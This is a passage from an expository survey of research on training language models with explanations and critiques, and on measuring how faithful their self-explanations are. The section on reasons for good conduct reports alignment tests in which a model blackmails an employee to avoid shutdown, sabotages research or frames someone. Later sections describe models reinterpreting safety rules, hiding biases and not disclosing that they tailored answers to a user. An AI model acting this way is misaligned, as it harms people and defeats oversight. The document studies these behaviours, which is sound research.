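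They also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and took the most common as the final answer. If it appeared n times, they counted the model's confidence as n/10. They then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated

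ECE = Σ (|B|/N) |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|

where B is a group, |B| is the number of answers in it and N is the total number of answers. A lower error is better. Explanations improved calibration on 12 of the 18 tasks. On the five tasks with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.506 after training on labels and 0.059 after training with explanations.

Accuracy and calibration tended to change together. Zhu and colleagues fitted the line

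improvement in calibration = 0.75 × change in accuracy + 0.046

According to this line, calibration improves unless accuracy falls by more than about six points. Training on explanations can therefore make a model slightly less accurate but better at indicating when it is unsure. This may be because different attempts at an explanation can lead to different answers, which lowers the model's measured confidence. But *EpiCaR* (2026) says that STaR often makes calibration worse, so the benefit may depend on the training procedure and the baseline.

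To find out why accuracy fell, Zhu and colleagues replaced the explanations with blank sequences of the same length. The drop disappeared, so the content of the explanations had caused it, not the format or the extra computation. They then examined 100 questions that only the label-trained model had answered correctly. In 75 cases the explanation was illogical or missed the point, and in another 23 it just repeated the problem.

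For example, one task is to classify what kind of thing a question asks about. For "What position did Willie Davis play in baseball?", the model wrote that the question is about a position and therefore about an entity, but the expected category was human beings. This may be another case where a reasonable explanation leads to the wrong label because the task has its own conventions.

This result is compatible with the success of shuffled explanations. A misleading explanation can change the answer only if it comes first, as it does in Zhu and colleagues' experiment.

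### The traces that people find easiest to read

If an explanation can train a model well without making sense, the best training text may not be the best text for readers. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested this in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, using questions about events that overlap in time. In one, the model has to say who else employed Morus Hasratyan while he worked for Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966. The relevant fact, given among several irrelevant ones, is that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975.

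Bhambri and colleagues fine-tuned two small models (Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B) and two larger ones (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B) on four kinds of text, always with correct final answers:

- the long reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on questions it had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces in under 100 words, written by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of the reasoning behind R1's answers, also written by GPT-4o-mini
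- short traces that a program built from the correct data, stating how the events are related in time and which fact answers the question

Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The program's traces were always correct, but models trained on them did worse than models trained on R1's traces, the summaries or the explanations.

Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people, 25 for each kind of text. Each person read five questions with answers and traces, and rated the traces from 1 to 5. For the last three rows of the table, lower scores are better.

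| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next steps were predictable | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
| Reasoning was understandable | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Each step was easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Helped explain the model's conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Consistent with the given facts | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
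| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1's traces got the worst score in every row, and the correct traces got the best in all but two. The differences between these two kinds of trace were statistically significant for all the qualities tested. The summaries did nearly as well as the correct traces on several questions, and readers found them less frustrating.

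These are ratings of plausibility and ease of reading. Bhambri and colleagues call the ratings of gaps and consistency with the facts "faithfulness", but Jacovi and Goldberg use the word differently. The study also did not test whether the traces helped people notice wrong answers.

The study also cannot separate the effect of readability from that of length. R1's traces are much longer than the others, so they give a student more text to learn from and a reader more to get through. Testing whether readability itself makes training worse would require readable and unreadable traces of the same length and with the same information.

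Apart from readability, the correct traces may also have trained poorly because they begin with a difficult extra task, classifying how the events are related in time (for example, as "during" or "overlap"). In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri and colleagues use the same type of trace and report that the two small models got this classification right only 47% and 39% of the time. In Hasratyan's case, Qwen3-1.7B chose the wrong category but still found the right fact, so it did not need the classification.

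That paper also compares correct traces with deliberately incorrect ones, in which both the category and the fact are wrong. The table shows how often the models' final answers were correct. MARCO consists of real search queries with passages that answer them.

| Questions and model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping events, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
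| Overlapping events, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping events, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |

Training on incorrect traces gave the best results for the two small models on overlapping events but the worst for the larger one, and correct traces were better on MARCO. These results and those for Qwen3-8B on mazes suggest that correctness may matter more for larger pretrained models. But the evidence comes from two models with 8 billion parameters and a few narrow tasks, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable.

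### Using one text for training and for readers

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose reasoning traces for their effect on performance and produce explanations for users separately. They point out that OpenAI's gpt-oss models already generate a summary for people to read alongside the trace. Separating the two seems sensible when accuracy is the priority, because developers can then train on useful traces even if people dislike reading them.

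However, a separate explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and summarising the trace does not necessarily solve this. The models trained on swapped traces often found the right path after writing out a search of what appeared to be a different maze. An accurate summary of that search would not help a reader understand why the path was right.

The same explanation can sometimes both train a model and help people judge its decisions. The short reasoning sequences that Cahlik and colleagues used improved both the answers and their agreement with the explanations, but those tasks had known rules that a program could check. For most other tasks, a developer who wants to show users the training text has to test its reasoning separately, because higher accuracy doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, as the medical model's extra errors show.

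## Explaining mistakes and rules during training

Most of the explanations discussed so far justify answers. Developers can also explain to a model what was wrong with its attempt, or why it should follow a rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the model only a score.

### A score and a critique of the same mistake

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a maze puzzle, in which the model has to find the shortest path across a grid with some blocked cells. The start is in the top left corner, and the destination is one column to the right and three rows down, with no blocked cells in between.

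The model moved one cell right, concluded that it could not go down from there, and answered that no path exists. This answer gets a pass/fail score of 0, the same as a path that runs into an obstacle. A second model, acting as a judge, wrote a critique pointing out that the cell below was open. The first model then tried again and correctly answered "right, down, down, down".

Scores are particularly unhelpful when a model keeps making the same mistake. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, samples several attempts at each question and favours those that score above the group's average. If the model answers in every attempt at a maze that no path exists, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. When Song and colleagues trained their model on scores alone, it got stuck giving this answer to every maze.

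Two different mistakes can also get the same score. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends books to someone who reads fantasy and adventure. Recommending finance books and recommending fantasy books the person has already read might both score badly, but the first mistake calls for a different genre and the second for new books in the same genre.

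The judge's critique of the maze located the error and also listed the remaining cells on the path, so the model only had to turn them into directions. The judge had 235 billion parameters and the model it criticised had 8 billion, so some of the benefit may come from a stronger model supplying answers, much as in distillation.

### Carrying corrections into first attempts

Users want a good answer the first time, and they rarely supply a critique. A model trained to revise its answers may get better at using critiques without getting better at first attempts. Song and colleagues propose two ways to address this problem.

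In self-distillation, the model learns to produce the revised answer straight away. It writes a first attempt at a question x₀, reads the critique, and writes a revision y₁. Training then changes the probability of y₁ given only the question, in the direction

E[(R(y₁) − b) ∇ log p(y₁ | x₀)]

For a puzzle, R is 1 if the revision is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the average score of the first attempts at that puzzle. Suppose one of eight first attempts is correct and all eight revisions are correct. Then b is 1/8 and each revision has a weight of 7/8. If b were the average score of the revisions, as in standard GRPO, each weight would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the eight correct revisions.

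The model is instructed not to mention the critique in its revision, so the training text reads like a fresh solution. STaR similarly deletes its hints before training, but it discards failed attempts, whereas self-distillation makes wrong revisions less likely.

The other method is feedback modelling, in which the model also learns to predict the judge's critique of each attempt. This adds a loss of −log p(c₀ | x₀, y₀), where y₀ is the attempt and c₀ is the critique. After training, the model can criticise its own attempts without a judge. These self-critiques improved its answers further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

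The table shows accuracy on first attempts, without any critique. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out who is lying. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition math problems, and the results shown are for models trained on a collection called DeepMath.

| Task | Before training | Scores only | Scores, critiques and revisions | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
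| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME24 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Both methods produced much larger gains on the puzzles, where the training and test problems were very similar, than in mathematics. Practice at revising, without either method, usually made little difference to first attempts, but on Binary Matrix it produced nearly all of the improvement.

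Song and colleagues also tested story writing, with a language model scoring the stories out of 10. Training on scores alone gave an average of 6.83, and self-distillation gave 8.80. A method that uses feedback to improve the text without changing the model's parameters reached 8.25, so most of the gain over training on scores alone did not require training the model.

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, they replaced each critique with one sentence stating whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the critiques did more than give the model another attempt. The test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from locating errors and how much from revealing the answer. Separating the two would require a judge that named only the first wrong step.

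### When the critique is wrong

The judge sees the question and the attempt but not the correct answer, so it can make mistakes. Self-distillation offers some protection when a program can check the final answer. If a bad critique leads to a wrong revision, the revision scores 0 and training makes that revision less likely. Story writing has less protection because the score also comes from a language model and may reflect similar biases.

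Feedback modelling has no such filter for the critiques themselves, so the model also learns to predict the wrong ones and might repeat the judge's mistakes when it later criticises its own work. Song and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may be noisy or subjective, and expect developers would have to filter it.

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that models trained with critiques in their input may learn to follow even incorrect critiques. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that training may reinforce a judge's biases.

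One could train the judge to write better critiques, but deciding which critiques to reward is hard. A judge that guesses whether an answer is correct will be right about half the time. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) reports that many critiques therefore reach the right verdict through wrong steps and usually get the same reward as sound ones. STaR has the same problem with yes-or-no questions.

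Another option is to reward the judge when its critiques lead to good revisions. According to *Critique-RL* (2025), a judge trained only this way became too conservative and encouraged the other model to keep its original answers. This may be because a judge can avoid spoiling correct answers by never asking for changes.

### Reasons for good conduct

Explaining a rule, unlike correcting a mistake, is meant to produce good behaviour in situations that nobody has listed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests this with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail the employee.

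Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce misconduct in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved properly in generated scenarios similar to the tests, but the rate fell only to 15%.

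They then generated new responses with an extra passage in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. The most effective passage described an assistant that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and leaves final decisions to humans. The assistant still declined to misbehave, but its responses contained more reasoning about ethics and values. They deleted the passage before training on these responses, which cut the rate to about 3%. A larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) cut it to about 1%.

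A very different dataset worked equally well with only 3 million tokens. It consisted of conversations in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant faced no dilemma of its own and had no actions to take. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on scenarios close to the tests. This is good evidence that training on the advice taught the model something more general than how to pass those tests.

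The reasons were in text written for users, because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's separate reasoning trace for these datasets. After training on the advice, the model responded to the blackmail test by listing five options, rejecting blackmail as unethical and choosing to accept the shutdown. Its behaviour clearly improved, but this does not show whether the reasons it wrote determined its choice.

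### Whether the reasons made the difference

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their datasets also differed in other ways. The passage about values could change what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. In one sample, the assistant faces an unfair performance measure and plans to document the problem, object openly and go through proper channels, which are good actions to imitate even without the reasons. The filter for the original transcripts checked only that the assistant had not misbehaved, so a response could pass by ignoring the opportunity to misbehave.

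The advice has a similar problem. Claude drafted each response, then reread it alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave, and rewrote it to fit better. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%. But the first drafts were also advice and presumably gave reasons, so the rewriting may have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both.

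The number of examples is a less likely explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. A more direct test would keep the recommendations the same and remove the reasons, or replace them with reasons from other dilemmas, much as Kumar and Talukdar swapped explanations between items.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs in which the narration gives the AI's reasons. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They admit that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

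### Teaching principles before behaviour

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) separates the explanation of a model's principles from the examples of its behaviour. A model spec is a document describing how a model should behave. The method trains the model on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it, after general training on text but before fine-tuning on conversations.

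In one experiment, two copies of a model learn the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, from the same conversations. Before that, one copy reads documents that attribute these preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other reads documents that attribute them to valuing American culture. After training, the first copy tends to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second takes more pro-American political positions. The same behaviour therefore generalizes differently depending on the reason given for it.

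They also tested two larger models on dilemmas like Anthropic's, using a spec that explains, for example, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgment. Midtraining and fine-tuning together reduced the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included reasoning traces, without midtraining, reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively.

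Li and colleagues then ran a fairer test of whether including the reasons helped. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules. The last two specs were the same length, and the amount of training text was the same for all three. Both additions reduced misalignment.

The reasons had a clearer advantage in stopping models from reinterpreting safety rules to justify harmful actions. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with rules alone, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Reasons seem to help a model apply rules as their authors intended, but much of the overall benefit may come from describing good behaviour in more detail.

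### How well midtraining holds up

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They wanted to know whether midtraining changes what a model learns from the conversations about cheese, or just makes it more pro-American or thrifty by itself. For a trait T, such as favouring cheaper things, they calculated

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(midtraining only) + T(neither)

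Here "fine-tuning" means training on the cheese conversations. The result is zero if the two kinds of training add their separate effects, and positive if they reinforce each other. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The cheese experiment therefore illustrates the idea well but is weak evidence for it.

The results on the dilemmas held up better. When Baines and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-32B, its misalignment rate was 6% with midtraining and 44% without. But when 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. When 20% did, the rate with midtraining was 67%, about the same as before any of this training. Qwen3-32B was more resistant.

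They also built a simpler test in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that prioritises crews who have had less work. Others read about dispatchers who maximise profit. The researchers then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice.

When the policies later conflicted, the largest model chose according to its documents about 90% of the time. Changing just 164 of the examples to favour the opposite policy cut this to 13% for the charter and 46% for profit. In conversation, however, the model trained on the charter still endorsed it about as often as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change in its behaviour.

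Midtraining also had limited success with rules that the fine-tuning examples did not demonstrate. For two such rules in the charter, it raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gains were smaller when the documents described these rules without showing anyone applying them.

These experiments are mainly about rules and motives. The instructions for writing the charter documents included the rules and the dispatchers' aim of applying them exactly, but no argument that the rules were good. The results for the dilemmas weakly suggest that a spec with convincing reasons for its rules might hold up better.

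Including reasons does not guarantee success, though. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes midtraining a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and why they avoided the alternative. The model did better on questions similar to the documents, but not on realistic tests of conversation and agentic work. On some tests, documents about AIs that behave badly worked better. The documents were about fictional AIs, not the model's own principles, and the later training included no safety training to build on them.

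### Rewarding good conduct directly

Another OpenAI study suggests that good behaviour can generalize widely without this kind of training on reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations in twelve fields, such as health, law and engineering. The conversations targeted 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

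The rewards depended on what a good response to each conversation should do and avoid. In one example, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease cannot find a study that the assistant cited earlier. A good response retracts the claim, invents no new citations and summarises the evidence with appropriate caution. These criteria assess the model's conduct, and although they sometimes require it to explain something, such as the remaining risks of a plan, they do not generally reward it for explaining why it behaves well.

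Compared with a model trained for equally long on ordinary data, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant on 33 evaluations, with the new model better on 30 and worse on three. The improvement depended partly on the rewards. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, whereas seven had improved with the original rewards.

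The model also became more cautious, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. It still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the comparison included only questions neither model refused, so refusals don't explain most of the improvement.

This does not refute Anthropic's results, because the two companies used different models, training methods and tests. But it suggests another reason why Anthropic's first dataset worked so poorly. Those transcripts only had to show an assistant avoiding misconduct in a narrow range of scenarios, whereas OpenAI's rewards specified good conduct in detail across many fields. More detailed rules also helped in Li and colleagues' experiment, even without reasons. Explaining why a rule exists and providing detailed criteria may both be good ways to specify the intended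 behaviour more fully.

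## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model's decision

Readers cannot tell from an explanation's wording whether it is faithful. For example, researchers gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B a caption about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, along with the hypothesis that the older man is outdoors. The model answered "neutral" and explained that he might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it answered "entailment" with a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies he is outdoors.

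The colour may have suggested a view of the building from outside, which would be a reasonable clue. But the second explanation doesn't mention the colour, so someone who read only that explanation would not suspect that one adjective had changed the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) report this case in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* and call the second explanation unfaithful.

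Comparing a model's explanations with each other reveals some problems. Camburu points out that if a model explains one answer with "There is a dog in the image" and another answer about the same image with "There is no dog in the image", then either the explanations are unfaithful or the model decides badly, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Explanations can also be consistent with each other yet always omit what determined the answers. Most tests therefore change the input and check whether the explanation fits what happens to the answer.

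Siegel and colleagues distinguish between testing whether an explanation describes how the model decided and testing whether the answer causally depends on the explanation's text. The answer can depend on the text only if the text comes first, but an explanation written after the answer can still describe the decision accurately.

### Influence and mention

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, give an imagined example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and must choose whether the motive was being helpful or taking credit. It chooses being helpful, but switches to taking credit when the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Only that word changed, so it must have caused the switch. A faithful explanation of the second choice would reflect that word, perhaps by noting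 that Jordan hid the work. An explanation that still praised Jordan's generosity would be unfaithful.

The test records whether each inserted word changes the model's answer and whether the explanation the model writes afterwards mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues propose a measure called Phi-CCT, which is the correlation between these two outcomes over many insertions.

Suppose researchers insert 200 words, with these results:

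| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not influential | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The correlation is

φ = (30 × 120 − 40 × 10) / √(70 × 130 × 40 × 160) = 3,200 / 7,631 ≈ 0.42

The score would be 1 if the model mentioned every influential word and no others, and 0 if it was no more likely to mention influential words than other words.

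An earlier version of the test measured only how often explanations mentioned the influential words. The model in the example would get 30 out of 40, or 75%. But a model that copied the whole input into every explanation would get 100%, even though its explanations would not show which words mattered. That model gets no credit under Phi-CCT, because it mentions irrelevant words just as often as influential ones. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model's expected score cannot be above zero if its mentions are statistically independent of influence.

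Phi-CCT also has a weakness, because its score depends on how rare influential words are. The model in the example mentions 75% of the influential words and 25% of the others. On ComVE, a test of common sense, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. If influential words were that rare, a model with the same two rates would score about 0.13, since nearly all the words it mentioned would have had no influence on its answer. This favours short explanations, which mention fewer words of any kind.

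Siegel and colleagues therefore add a measure called F-AUROC, which uses only the two rates. They ask the model for explanations of different lengths, plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned, and measure the area under the curve. A model that mentions words at random scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. The model in the example would score 0.75 from that one pair of rates, no matter how rare the influential words were.

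Siegel and colleagues applied their tests to 75 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally gave more faithful explanations than smaller ones from the same family, and faithfulness rose with accuracy on the task. The researchers caution that this trend might not hold where people would object to a model's real reasons. On ordinary common-sense questions, an accurate model can probably give an explanation that is both convincing and true.

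The test also uses a program that only checks whether the inserted word appears in the explanation, so an explanation containing "greyish" passes however it uses the word. The test can also fail accurate explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) note in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that an insertion may change the model's decision by shifting its focus to other parts of the input. An explanation that cited only those parts would be accurate but would fail the test.

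### Hints and preferences

Other tests insert a hint instead of a neutral word. The prompt might add that the suggested answer is (A). If the model then switches to (A), its explanation fails the test unless it mentions the suggestion.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, check whether a reasoning trace includes a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user. They argue that mentioning the user's politics is not enough, because a trace might note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side as if on its merits.

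The questions have no agreed answer. One is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Evidence of the user's preference appears either in the user's message or in tool output, such as emails. It is either a direct summary or raw text from which the model must infer the preference. Between 43% and 58% of answers followed the preference in each of these four conditions.

When the evidence came from a tool instead of the prompt, all 15 models tested (open-weight models from eight families) were less likely to disclose that they had tailored their answers, even though the wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model was also less likely to disclose tailoring when it had to infer the preference. A model that usually discloses tailoring when the evidence is in the prompt may therefore do so much less often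 as an agent that reads somebody's emails.

The exact rates are uncertain because language models judged the traces, and a second judge found more admissions for every model than the first did. The measure also has the same flaw as the earlier insertion test. It covers only answers that followed the preference, so a model could get a perfect score by saying in every trace that it was tailoring its answer.

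In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a different concern about hints, that better models follow misleading ones less often and so leave less to measure. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, in which the company admits it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Gema and colleagues' results suggest that the problem is less serious for questions of opinion, where following the user's preference is not a mistake that training would remove.

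### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. If a model says that a patient probably has heart disease and cites the patient's age, an observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

The test uses a second language model, the predictor, as the observer. It sees the original question and the model's answer, then a slightly different question, and it predicts the model's answer to that. It does this once with the model's explanation and once without. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

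NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 78%, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. A gain of 1 means the predictor is always right once it has the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanation lowers its accuracy.

The altered questions need to be chosen carefully. Mayne and colleagues describe an earlier example in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by giving their weights. The next question is whether a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, the observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which no explanation of the first answer would include. Random edits can also produce nonsense, such as medically inconsistent patient records.

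They avoided both problems by using real records from seven datasets. Six cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income and bank marketing. The seventh has dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit. For the first six, each altered question was another record from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. In all, they used 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models that explained their answers, and five predictors.

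Explanations helped the predictors for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%. The table shows some of these results. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
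| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The gain rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but not among the proprietary ones. Parcalabescu and Frank also found no trend with size in their tests. Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models are more faithful may therefore apply mainly to the step from very weak models to reasonably capable ones.

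The gain also varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where some models' explanations did harm. Gemma 3 12B's gain there was −30.4%.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car continue and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who had believed its explanation would have predicted that it would continue again. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

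In this case the explanation concealed a bias. In the data on income, however, changing a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changing their sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures seem to come mainly from the difficulty of putting into words how a model reasons about the features most relevant to the task, not from attempts to hide social bias.

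A model that gives different answers to the same question on different attempts cannot be predicted perfectly, however good its explanations are. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible gain by asking two models every question many times. The actual gain was 35.6% for Qwen 3 32B, compared with a best possible 77.8%, and 34.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 91.0%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

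The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.2, date from December 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. The study's positive results come from yes-or-no decisions about a short list of features, which are probably among the easiest decisions to explain. But *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, reports that on open-ended prompts, explanations from two Qwen models helped predict the models' behaviour only when the models had special training and the predictor was weak.

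### Whether the predictor needs the explanation

A predictor can be right without learning anything about the model, by answering the question itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested this by having language models predict the output of text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. Explanations of three kinds, including free-form ones, added little.

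*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tells its predictor to predict the other model's behaviour instead of answering the question. When Poché and colleagues similarly told the predictor to imitate the classifier, scores generally fell, so the instruction did not solve the problem.

They also tried hiding the names of the categories, so the predictor had to choose between labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1". This rewarded explanations that revealed the names. An "explanation" consisting of the word "surgeon" beat all the real explanations of the same type, because it showed which profession Class_0 stood for.

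NSG avoids the most serious form of this problem. It subtracts the accuracy that the predictor reaches without the explanation. The predictor sees the model's first answer in both conditions, so an explanation cannot raise the score by revealing that answer. A predictor that ignored the explanations would produce a gain of zero.

The gain still depends on which model is predicting. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B as a predictor from 65.0% to 76.9%, but that of Gemini 3 Flash only from 79.4% to 84.2%. By the formula, these are gains of about 34% and 23%. Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often a small change to the question would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it.

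NSG can also fall when nothing is wrong with the explanations. *Self-CTRL* (2026) notes that if a model's behaviour becomes more predictable in general, accuracy without explanations rises, which leaves less room for explanations to improve it. NSG is therefore a better measure of how much an explanation helps a particular observer than of its absolute faithfulness. It does not by itself show whether the explanation helps a human observer.

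### Whether a model can explain itself at all

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, objects to calling a model's account of its own answer an explanation of the model. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation, just as it did for the answer. An explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, the parameters or the activations (the numbers the network computes while producing the answer). Sarkar argues that if the model cannot draw on that information when it writes, its text cannot reflect it, even if the user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. Sarkar calls this text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain.

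One reply is that an explanation does not have to describe the mechanism. "I answered yes because of the patient's age" does not mention activations, but it is true or false, and changing the age will help to show which. Sarkar accepts that people explain their own behaviour without mentioning neurons and that this usually works. But people who ask a model to explain itself expect more than a plausible reason, and Sarkar is right that nothing in the procedure guarantees they will get more.

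Another reply is to test whether models have any special knowledge of their own decisions. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. If an explanation were only a plausible story about the answer, the replacement should work just as well.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
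|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by statistically significant margins. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decisions. A reasoning trace might explain the advantage in models that reason before they answer, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without one.

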